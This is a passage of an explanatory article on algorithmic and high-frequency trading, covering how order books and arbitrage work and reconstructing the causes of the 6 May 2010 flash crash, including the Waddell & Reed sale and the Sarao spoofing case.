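# Algorithmic trading faster than human intervention: flash crashes, anomaly detection and joint situational awareness

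## How automated markets work and how fast they move

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price, size or routing of orders. Around 1990, most financial markets still centred on a floor where people traded face to face. Programs now do most of the trading in the large share markets of the United States and Europe, and they place, change and cancel orders in microseconds (millionths of a second) to milliseconds (thousandths). A person needs more than a tenth of a second to react to the simplest signal, and usually minutes to understand what has gone wrong in a market. This gap drew wide attention on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 6% in some five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators and researchers have since tried to establish how often fast trading destabilises prices, and which safeguards still work when trading is too fast for human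 supervisors to keep up.

### The order book

A modern exchange runs on a matching engine, a computer system that receives buy and sell orders and executes a trade when two match. The New York Stock Exchange keeps its engines in a data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, about 30 miles from Manhattan, according to a 2011 article by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in the London Review of Books. Unmatched orders wait in the order book, which ranks them by price, with the highest bid first among buy orders. Orders at the same price are ranked by time of arrival, earliest first.

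A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. It trades immediately if it meets an acceptable order on the other side, and any untraded part joins the order book, the list of waiting orders. A market order sets no price and trades at once against the best orders waiting on the other side. A cancellation removes whatever part of an order has not yet traded. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, applied such rules message by message to more than 47 billion orders to rebuild the order book of the Shenzhen Stock Exchange.

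The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. It depends on the spread and the number of shares waiting behind the best price. Suppose buyers have bid for 500 shares at $100.00, 300 at $99.90 and 200 at $99.50. A market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up all three bids. The seller receives $50,000, then $29,970, then $19,900, an average of $99.87 a share.

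Many such bids come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the spread. *The race to zero* (Haldane, 2011), a speech by the Bank of England's then director for financial stability, likens the spread to an insurance premium against two risks. The shares a market maker holds may lose value before it can sell them, and the trader on the other side may be better informed (adverse selection). When either risk grows, a market maker can widen its spread or cancel its orders. On the old New York trading floor, the official market makers had to keep trading going with their own capital, and in return they got a private view of the order book. Electronic trading has largely ended both the duty and the privilege, according to MacKenzie's essay in the London Review of Books.

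Now let the market makers withdraw four fifths of the bids in the example, and let the next buyers stand at $95.

| Bid price | Shares sold, full book | Shares sold, thinned book |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 500 | 100 |
| $99.90 | 300 | 60 |
| $99.50 | 200 | 40 |
| $95.00 | 0 | 800 |
| **Average price received** | **$99.87** | **about $95.97** |

The seller's order is the same in both cases, so the cancellations alone cost the seller almost $3,900. They also cause the last trade to take place at $95.00 instead of $99.50. Any program that follows the latest price then detects a 5% fall from $100, and some of those programs will respond by selling.

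### How prices in different places stay together

The same share usually trades in several places at once. According to Haldane, the New York Stock Exchange handled about 80% of trading in its listed shares in 2005, but around 24% by February 2011, after new rules had encouraged competition between venues. Some of the rival venues are "dark pools", which hide waiting orders. Order books are still the main mechanism in Europe, where they handled roughly 75–80% of share trading between 2022 and 2025, according to the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026).

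Arbitrage keeps prices on different venues close together. If a share costs $50.00 on one venue and $50.02 on another, a program can buy at the first and sell at the second until the difference disappears. Arbitrage also links the prices of related instruments, such as shares, index futures and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). A futures contract sets the price now for a purchase or sale at a later date, and index futures track a whole share index such as the S&P 500. An ETF holds a basket of shares or bonds, and its own shares trade on an exchange throughout the day. Large dealers can swap the basket for fund shares and back again, so they can profit from a gap between the two prices, and their trades close it.

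Arbitrage also carries shocks from one market to another. A large sale of index futures pushes their price below that of the underlying shares. Arbitrage programs then buy the cheap futures and sell the shares, which spreads the selling pressure to the stock market even though nobody had set out to sell shares. The link between the markets is loose over very short intervals. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of research on trading rules, notes that correlations that look firm on a human timescale break down over microseconds. Each break leaves somebody's quote out of date, and trading firms race to trade against it.

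### Kinds of trading algorithm

Execution algorithms serve investors who have already decided what to buy or sell. A pension fund that offers a million shares in one order will push the price down, so its algorithm cuts the order into slices. A volume-participation algorithm sizes each slice in proportion to the number of shares traded in, say, the previous minute. The more common volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm plans its slices from the trading volumes of earlier days, and neither type has to be very fast.

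Other algorithms earn money from trading itself. Electronic market makers revise their quotes with every shift in supply and demand. Statistical arbitrage programs are designed to profit when a disturbed price pattern returns to normal; the simplest buy a share when it falls a set distance below its moving average and sell when it rises above. A more contentious group exploits other programs, for instance by detecting a large VWAP order, buying ahead of it and selling to it at a higher price. This is legal, but traders can be penalized for spoofing, which means misleading others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

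High-frequency trading (HFT) can serve several of these purposes, since the term describes how a firm trades. HFT firms rely on very low latency (the delay between an event and a system's response), trade very often and hold positions briefly. The entry for *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* in Britain's FCA Handbook reproduces the EU's legal definition, which has three elements: infrastructure that minimises latency, such as computers housed beside the exchange's own; a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes individual orders without human intervention; and a high rate of messages during the day. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out that EU law defines the wider class of algorithmic trading broadly. Trading qualifies if a program sets even one parameter of an order, such as its price or timing, but not if the program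 only chooses the venue.

It is well established that algorithms do most of the trading, but estimates of the automated share depend heavily on which of these definitions a study uses. Algorithms of every kind, including HFT, accounted for 92% of US share volume in 2019, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). The Dutch markets authority, AFM (2023), put them at 74% of transactions on Dutch capital markets. HFT's share is harder to measure, and any single figure for it is doubtful. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* collects estimates between 26% and 61% of US volume for the years 2006 to 2018. In Europe, ESMA examined a single sample of 100 shares in May 2013 and put HFT at 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA* (2014).

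An AI trading agent is a system built on machine learning or a language model that chooses its own actions towards a goal. Most AI in trading today has a narrower role. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, separates AI that supplies an input from AI that makes part of the decision. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm may use a learned model to forecast prices and volumes, while ordinary code still splits up the order and sends it. An AI order router decides more, because it picks the venue, and a trading bot that imitates a trader's judgement decides more still. In February 2026, FMSB found no fully autonomous trading system and knew of no generative AI used directly in trading.

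*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority found autonomous trading still limited. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The answers were self-reported, and only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

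These answers can mislead a reader who takes "autonomous" to mean "without a person approving each order". HFT has been autonomous in that sense from the start, because its legal definition requires it. Firms still don't let AI decide what to trade and why. People control a conventional algorithm mostly through its settings and through fixed limits, such as a maximum order size. FMSB describes these limits as separate from the AI and applied to its output before it reaches the market.

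### Machine time and human time

By 2011 the fastest venues could execute a trade in about 10 microseconds. Haldane calculated that this allowed some 40,000 consecutive trades in the blink of an eye. How fast prices change matters more to a person watching a screen. Guo and colleagues found that in the first hour of trading in Shenzhen, the best quotes changed between 1.3 and 7.1 times a second on average, depending on company size and the half-hour. The changes came in bursts, with more than half following the previous one within 100 milliseconds. In shares of the battery maker CATL, they counted 22 updates to the order book within 50 milliseconds. The fastest human response, to a sudden sound, takes about 140 milliseconds, so many quotes are gone before anyone could act on them. Small investors in China see even fewer of these changes because their trading apps refresh every three to six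 seconds.

Automated trading also has delays. A message took around 16 milliseconds to travel by optical fibre from Chicago, where the main US index futures trade, to the share-trading computers in New Jersey, and no signal could make the trip in less than four, because of the speed of light. Programs in the two places therefore never have exactly the same market data at the same moment.

Diagnosing a problem takes far longer than reacting to it. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital began using a faulty algorithm that mistakenly placed about $7 billion of orders in more than 150 stocks in less than an hour, which cost the firm $460 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*. Reacting quickly would have helped Knight's staff little until they knew which system to stop. No comparable measurement exists for a decision that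 several organisations must take together, but if each must understand its own part of the problem before agreeing to act, the decision takes at least as long as the slowest diagnosis plus the time they spend talking.

| Event | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A venue executes an order (2011) | 10 to 124 microseconds | Haldane; London Review of Books |
| A message travels from Chicago to New Jersey by fibre (2011) | 16 milliseconds | London Review of Books |
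| One best quote replaces another | under 100 milliseconds in more than half of cases | Guo and colleagues |
| A person reacts to a sudden sound | 140 milliseconds | London Review of Books |
| A person blinks | 300 to 400 milliseconds | Haldane |
| A firm traces a fault in its own system | minutes, sometimes most of an hour | inferred from the Knight Capital case |
| Several organisations agree on a response | longer than the slowest diagnosis | inference |

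### What automation improved

The most visible gain for ordinary investors is cheaper trading. Around 1990 a human market maker's spread on a US share could reach 25 cents; by 2011 the spread was often one cent, according to the London Review of Books. Haldane showed that spreads in Britain, adjusted for volatility, fell by about nine tenths between 2004 and 2011. Automation is not the only cause, since US exchanges also switched from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001. But early studies that isolated the effect of algorithmic trading, summarised by Aldridge, also found that it narrowed spreads. They found that it made quotes more informative too, meaning that news entered prices through revised quotes without waiting for a trade.

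Later research suggests that this depends on which side of the trade the fast firm is on. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a model on 2009 Nasdaq records that identify HFT firms, then used it to estimate HFT activity in 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023. They separated firms that post waiting orders from firms that trade against other people's waiting orders. A one-standard-deviation rise in posting waiting orders was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same rise in trading against them was associated with 38% higher spreads. Because fast trading also responds to market conditions, they put more weight on the opposite directions of these associations than on their exact sizes.

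Market rules also affect how fast firms trade. In China, investors generally cannot resell a share on the day they buy it, which makes continuous market making expensive and pushes fast firms towards taking liquidity. Guo and colleagues used differences in message delay between groups of Shenzhen shares at the market's opening to study the effects of faster data. It increased short-term price variation and adverse selection, and modestly reduced pricing errors.

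The dispute most relevant to crashes is whether the cheap liquidity lasts. Haldane, with the 2010 crash in mind, thought it might be illusory, plentiful in calm markets and gone in turbulent ones. Ibikunle and colleagues, however, found that the link between HFT market making and lower spreads grew 28% stronger during the COVID-19 turmoil, even as spreads widened sharply across the market. Both can be true, because a crash can happen in the five minutes after a firm cancels its quotes, yet if the firm then returns, it will look dependable in daily data covering weeks of crisis.

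### Flash crashes and systemic risk

A flash crash is a large, very fast price fall that reverses soon afterwards and has no explanation in news about the asset's value, such as a profit warning. The definition sets no minimum size or speed, so researchers choose their own thresholds and their counts differ. Traders who sold during the fall do not recover their losses when the price rebounds. If the share in the worked example is back at $100 a minute later, the seller has still sold 800 shares at $95.

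Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads until the financial system as a whole works badly. Most flash crashes do not go that far, but Haldane worried that the potential for systemic risk had grown. Between 2005 and 2010, US shares were more volatile than in the preceding 15 years, and a rise in volatility spread more readily from one share to another. That period includes the 2008 banking crisis, however, and he conceded that the coincidence with HFT did not establish cause.

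In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern about AI, warning that autonomous systems could amplify volatility and strain liquidity as their use expands, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee had looked at agents in different institutions that respond to similar information. Shared suppliers are a second source of risk, because a faulty software update at one supplier could make several trading firms' risk calculations wrong at the same moment. In the UK survey that 凤凰网 relayed, outside providers supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships.

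## The crash of 6 May 2010, reconstructed

At about 2:41 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down that day, began a fall of 5–6% that lasted less than five minutes. They recovered most of that loss in the next quarter of an hour. The reconstruction of those minutes is unusually detailed because the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, could demand trading records that outsiders never see. Their staffs published a joint final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010 (dated in the CFTC's official list of the documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash*, an account-by-account study of the futures market by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's narrative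 at length.

The two instruments that matter most are the E-mini and SPY. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SPY is an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the same index and trades on several share exchanges, including Nasdaq in New Jersey. Arbitrage normally keeps their prices moving together.

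### Thirteen minutes of selling

Traders were nervous well before the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the joint report, Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, attributed this largely to worsening economic news from Europe and added that "there was no one culprit". Waiting buy orders in the E-mini market fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*.

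Very little of this decline showed on a trader's screen. CME published only the ten price levels on each side of the last trade, a range of about 0.25% in either direction. The number of waiting orders close to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed narrow even while prices were dropping. Bids were missing further down, but only someone with the full order book could have noticed.

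At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The joint report does not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it would sell faster whenever trading picked up, whatever the reason. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the company had previously made a sale on this scale by combining manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

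At first the market absorbed the sales. The buyers included HFT firms, other intermediaries and investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold SPY or the underlying shares, which passed part of the selling pressure on to the share market within minutes. HFT firms hold only small positions, however, and shortly before 2:45:28 they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline. The price dropped further as they sold.

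The joint report calls what happened next a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in that period, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 because they were mostly trading with one another. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an early draft of the account-level study, describes the same pattern. Each trade between these firms counted as volume, although it brought the contract no closer to a buyer who would keep it. An algorithm with a 9% target would respond to 27,000 contracts of volume by selling about 2,400 more.

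The waiting buy orders had shrunk to about 15,000 contracts at 2:40 and to fewer than 1,050 at 2:45:28, under 1% of the morning's level. At the pace of the previous 15 seconds, sellers could have used up the remaining orders in less than a second. By then the fund company's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, a little less than half of its order.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, called Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-mini. It interrupts chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. In a thin order book, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and the price can fall very quickly. If triggered stop orders would move the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction, the matching engine stops executing trades for a set time, in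 this case five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading then resumes with an auction like the one that opens the trading day.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to climb. Aldrich and colleagues date the E-mini's full recovery to 2:55, while according to the joint report it was "back to nearly" its earlier level by 3:08. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving traders time to supply liquidity. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing partly supports the claim, since the fall stopped at the pause and did not resume.

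The pause also could not have worked by giving people time to understand the problem. Five seconds is long enough for a program to send new bids and for a person to notice that something is wrong, but hardly long enough for anyone to find out what. The fund company's algorithm kept running through the recovery and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by 2:51.

### Shares at a penny

Many individual shares hit their most extreme prices after the futures market had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to a legal study that Aldrich and colleagues quote. The same study records a trade in Apple at almost $100,000 a share.

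The trades at a cent and at nearly $100,000 came from stub quotes, which are placeholders that nobody expected to trade. Market makers in shares had to quote both buying and selling prices at all times, and one who wished to stop trading could meet this duty by quoting such extreme prices. Once the real bids had gone, a stub quote was the best price left for a market order to sell. Many of the sell orders that reached stub quotes were stop-loss orders from small investors, triggered by the falling prices.

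The real bids had gone because the firms behind them had withdrawn, each for its own reasons. Through the summer of 2010, SEC staff in teams of 20 or more interviewed market makers, HFT firms, brokers, fund managers and exchanges. Berman reports that the firms had reached their own limits on positions, risk and losses, and that their systems could not always cope. Many also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on faulty data would have been unsafe, and the firms did not necessarily want to trade at those prices even if they were correct. Many of the withdrawals were deliberate and prudent for the individual firm, but together they emptied the order books.

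Shares of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, were down 23% on the day at one point and 36% a minute later, with almost 500,000 shares changing hands in that minute. They then rose by more than a quarter in five minutes. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have absorbed the sales, but the whole market did not provide it. Speed alone does not explain the lack of buyers, because people had a minute or more to see the bargain and most who saw it did not trust it.

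The firms that withdrew that afternoon told the SEC that two disruptions had not impeded them much, because they sent orders directly to each exchange. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in many of its shares under a local price-limit rule, and other exchanges had stopped sending orders to Arca, where most exchange-traded funds were listed. Investigators had expected these disruptions to be the explanation, since both seemed likely to have broken the links between venues.

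A group of 17 HFT firms also accounted for 40–50% of the dollar volume in the share market that day, roughly their usual share. About half of their orders traded immediately against waiting orders, so they took about as much liquidity as they supplied. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers, in step with the rest of the market. After 2:45, when buyers for individual shares were most needed, the firms' activity "dropped off considerably".

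Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. The SEC at first counted 286 securities with cancelled trades, but the number was higher in the final report. An investor who had sold Accenture for a cent got the shares back, but one who had sold Procter & Gamble at a 36% loss did not, because the loss was below the 60% threshold.

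### Fifteen thousand accounts

Price records show when the market fell but not who was buying and selling. Kirilenko and colleagues had CFTC data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side, the time to the nearest second, and which of the two orders had been waiting in the book. Over 15,000 accounts traded. The data leave out orders that never traded, so the study cannot show who cancelled bids.

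E-mini traders carry no official labels, so the researchers sorted accounts by behaviour. They looked for intermediaries, meaning accounts that buy and sell all day without building up a position. An account qualified if it met three conditions on the days before the crash:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
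- Its position at the end of each minute stayed close to where it finished the day. The typical distance, a root mean square over the 405 minutes of trading, averaged no more than 0.5% of daily volume.

To count as an intermediary, an account that traded 100,000 contracts a day could end the day at most 5,000 contracts from zero, and could typically stray only 500 from its closing position. The study labels the 16 busiest intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers". Because the sorting used only data from 3 to 5 May, an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect which group it was in.

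The other categories depend on each day's trading. An account is a Fundamental Buyer if its net purchases for the day were at least 15% of its volume, and a Fundamental Seller if its net sales were. Both groups were probably mostly institutions that wanted a lasting position. Small Traders traded fewer than 10 contracts. The study calls everyone else Opportunistic, and this group probably includes many arbitrageurs.

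The most useful result is that the intermediaries were prepared to hold only a fraction of the contracts being sold. The 16 High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, while the fund company was selling 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares to offset the purchases.

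Whether the fast firms made things worse is harder to settle, and the study itself changed emphasis over the years. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, a later draft, concluded that HFT firms did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling pressure exacerbated it. The final version says instead that their trading pattern "did not change" as prices fell. This statement rests on a regression that relates the group's position to the price, second by second:

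Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δyₜ is its change since the previous second, and Δpₜ is the change in price, counted in minimum price steps. The β terms measure how the group's trading relates to current price changes and those in the past 20 seconds. β₀ is negative for Market Makers, who buy as the price falls, as textbook market makers do, and positive for High Frequency Traders, who sell as it falls. On ordinary days, High Frequency Traders also buy just before the price rises, which fits the theory that they trade against quotes that slower traders have not yet updated.

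During the crash, the relationship between prices and positions stayed the same for High Frequency Traders but changed for Market Makers. So High Frequency Traders seem to have traded on 6 May as they did every day, holding little and selling within seconds of a price drop. This does limited harm when other buyers are near, but it adds to the fall when the market has to absorb 30,000 contracts. The two versions of the paper are therefore easier to reconcile than their abstracts suggest. Still, the evidence for amplification is weaker than the 2011 wording implies. The final version draws no causal conclusions from the regression, because prices and positions influence each other. The remaining evidence is that High Frequency Traders' sale of some 2,000 contracts coincided with a steep part of the decline.

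HFT firms traded many more futures contracts than usual that day. Their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled. These data give little support to the common belief that the firms deserted the market. However, a firm can trade heavily and still be a poor source of liquidity if it sells its purchases within seconds.

### The large sale as a cause

The joint report attributed the crash to the combination of a thin, nervous market and a very large sale by an algorithm that ignored price. CME Group objected at once. In a reply reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the company pointed out that the sale's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million, and less than 9% of trading during the sale. It regarded the sale as a legitimate hedge, entered in a normal manner.

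These percentages are correct, but volume is a poor benchmark for the order's size because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Hot-potato trading therefore makes any given sale look smaller. It is better to compare the order with the buying interest available. The order was larger than all the waiting bids in the mid-afternoon book combined, and more than 12 times what the intermediaries would hold between them.

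The timing is a more serious problem. The algorithm started at 2:32, but the steep fall did not come until nine or ten minutes later, and the algorithm sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. If this company's selling had simply pushed the price down, the price should have started falling earlier and not rebounded until the selling ended. Berman conceded that the individual sales did not match the price moves, but said the order worked through its effect on other traders, which took several minutes to build up. The inventory data fit this account. Intermediaries and arbitrageurs absorbed the early sales until they had as much as they wanted, while other bids were disappearing. After the pause, buyers came back, and the algorithm kept selling without visible damage.

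Rough arithmetic also supports the joint report. In the 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that Fundamental Sellers sold about 80,000 contracts and Fundamental Buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, sales would have been about 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed. This assumes that the counts cover the same minutes and that everyone else would have traded as before, and the second assumption is doubtful in a falling market.

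Nanex, a market data company, disputed that the algorithm had been aggressive, arguing that it never sent orders that would trade immediately. But the finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records and, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

### Sarao's orders deep in the book

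Almost five years after the crash, the US government alleged another cause. On 17 April 2015 the CFTC filed a complaint against Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in London, and a court unsealed it four days later, according to CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015). The CFTC and the Department of Justice, which brought criminal charges, both accused Sarao of spoofing the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, and of contributing materially to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea established that the conduct was illegal, but not how it affected prices on 6 May.

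The alleged method used a program to place large sell orders above the best offer, typically 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh price levels. The orders were too far from the market to trade, but other participants could see them. A program that tracked the balance between buy and sell orders might have predicted a fall in price from the extra 2,400 contracts and sold. The economist Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, presented an analysis in which such imbalances affected later prices.

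Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim using millisecond records of every change to the ten published levels of the E-mini order book. In the half hour before the crash, sell orders outweighed buy orders by an unusual margin. The excess was at the deeper levels, as the charges implied, while the first four looked balanced. They then tested whether such imbalances predicted price changes over the next five seconds, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts on levels four to seven was associated with a price change of at most −0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. A richer model, which let prices, trades and imbalances affect one another for two minutes, also produced tiny effects.

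When the researchers removed 6 May from the sample, the link between those levels and later prices lost its statistical significance, as one would expect if Sarao's program happened to be running on a day when the market fell for other reasons. There is also reason to doubt that the imbalance caused the crash, because several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash. On 6 May itself, the imbalance had been building since about two o'clock, so it does not explain why the price collapsed at 2:41.

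None of this proves that the spoofing was harmless. The regressions estimate an average effect over at most two minutes, mostly in markets with many more buyers. False sell orders left in the book for an hour might have discouraged some buyers from staying, and 2,400 contracts matter more when only 15,000 remain on the other side. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out such a mechanism after the fact. They also make the legal argument that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. On the published evidence, the spoofing may have helped make the market fragile, but it is unlikely to have triggered the crash.

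### When the futures and the fund came apart

The prices of the E-mini and SPY stopped moving together during the crash, and some researchers see this breakdown of arbitrage as an important part of what happened. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose timings Aldrich and colleagues report, found that the gap opened at about 2:44:27 and closed at about 2:53:33. Aldrich and colleagues found that, before the pause, traders in New Jersey still adjusted their SPY orders on Nasdaq when the E-mini price changed in Chicago. They did so after a delay of 7 to 8 milliseconds, close to the physical minimum for optical fibre.

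| Time | E-mini and SPY prices in line? | SPY orders follow E-mini price changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:44:27 | Yes | Yes |
| 2:44:27 to 2:45:28 | No | Yes |
| 2:45:33 to 2:53:33 | No | No |
| 2:53:33 to about 2:55 | Yes | No |
| After about 2:55 | Yes | Yes |

The breakdown cannot have started the crash, because prices had already been falling steeply for more than two minutes when the gap appeared. The timing is also evidence against a communications failure as the cause of the gap, because for the first minute programs in New Jersey still reacted to Chicago within milliseconds, though evidently not by enough to bring the two prices together. The breakdown could still have deepened the last minute of the fall, since arbitrageurs had been among the main buyers of futures.

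The gap later widened to a size that traders would normally compete to exploit. From shortly after 2:46:30, SPY traded above the E-mini for about three minutes, at times by five index points or more. At $50 a point, a trader who bought one E-mini contract and sold the matching amount of SPY at a five-point gap stood to gain $250 with little risk. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that arbitrageurs could not take on more of this trade. Buying futures and selling SPY had been the profitable trade throughout the decline, so these firms already had large positions on both exchanges and were close to the limits agreed with the companies that guarantee their trades. This is a conjecture, but it agrees with what firms told the SEC about hitting their limits.

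The table also gives reason to qualify the favourable view of the five-second pause. The pause stopped the fall in the E-mini, but the futures and share markets then stayed disconnected for most of ten minutes, during which Accenture traded at a cent. CME could halt only its own market, and the share market had no equivalent pause at the time. The joint report's sequence and these timings are consistent with the pause having stabilised the futures market while the share market went through a separate crisis.

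Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of SPY trades on the public data feed began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, and that the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as delayed, as the rules required, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Stale prices may have frightened traders away until they could see from the labels that the reports were late, or heavy trading may simply have caused the delay. The SEC's interviews support the second explanation, because most firms that supply liquidity relied on direct feeds from the exchanges. But the labelling began so soon after the pause that timing alone cannot separate their effects on the recovery.

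### One crash and few comparisons

The order of events can rule out causes. Bids collapsed in the E-mini before they collapsed in individual shares, so the collapse in shares did not start the crash, and neither did the breakdown of arbitrage. Account records can also establish a mechanism, such as intermediaries' unwillingness to hold more than a small amount. But no one can rerun the afternoon without the fund company or without Sarao, and researchers do not have the trading programs' code. To show that a cause was necessary, they have to compare 6 May with other days.

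The fund company had sold a similar amount over more than five hours without a crash, which suggests that the pace of the sale or the state of the market mattered. Deep imbalances in April did no visible harm. On 9 August 2011, CME's busiest day for messages up to the time of the study, the market was under similar stress and handled more message traffic than on 6 May. Prices between 2:15 and 3:15 followed much the same path except for the plunge, so heavy traffic alone is not enough to cause a crash. Each of these days differed from 6 May in several ways, however, so none of them isolates a single cause. The best-supported account remains the joint report's combination of thin bids and a sale that ignored price, with fast intermediaries passing contracts around in between. Aldrich and colleagues found this account sufficient to explain the data, though others may be sufficient too.

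The sources are not fully independent. The joint report drew partly on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, all four of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Their agreement with the report is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Aldrich and colleagues used separate data from CME and Nasdaq, so their support for the same explanation is stronger evidence.

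The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash and, in Berman's words, contained "no real explanations". It included the sale of 75,000 contracts, but the staff could not yet say whether the sale mattered. The final report came out 147 days after the crash.

Most of the delay came from the stock market. All E-mini trades take place on one exchange, so the CFTC had its data within a few weeks. Each stock exchange kept records in its own format, and a dedicated SEC team needed about three months, until mid-August, to combine them in one database. Even matching a quote with a trade was difficult. Experts at the exchanges warned that a reconstruction to the millisecond was impossible, and the SEC mostly worked minute by minute, although the firms it was studying could trade thousands of times in that interval.

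Berman argued for a consolidated audit trail, a single record of every order and trade that the SEC had proposed in late May 2010. Berman gave the speech on 13 October, five months after the crash, and said it could have come "a few months" earlier if the audit trail had already been in place. Even with far better data, then, the explanation would have taken at least weeks.

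## Investigations of later failures

In the 2010 crash, liquidity collapsed across a whole market, and no single firm could have restored the missing bids. Other failures start inside one firm that sends orders by mistake, and that firm can end the problem by cancelling them if it realises that the orders are its own. Runaway orders at the broker Knight Capital in 2012 and a mistyped order at Citigroup in 2022 were failures of this kind. Liquidity collapsed across whole markets in US government bonds in 2014, sterling in 2016 and cryptocurrencies in 2025. Most of what is known about the crypto crash comes from researchers and data companies, while official investigators reconstructed the other four later events.

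### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, divided each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to the way Knight installed this code.

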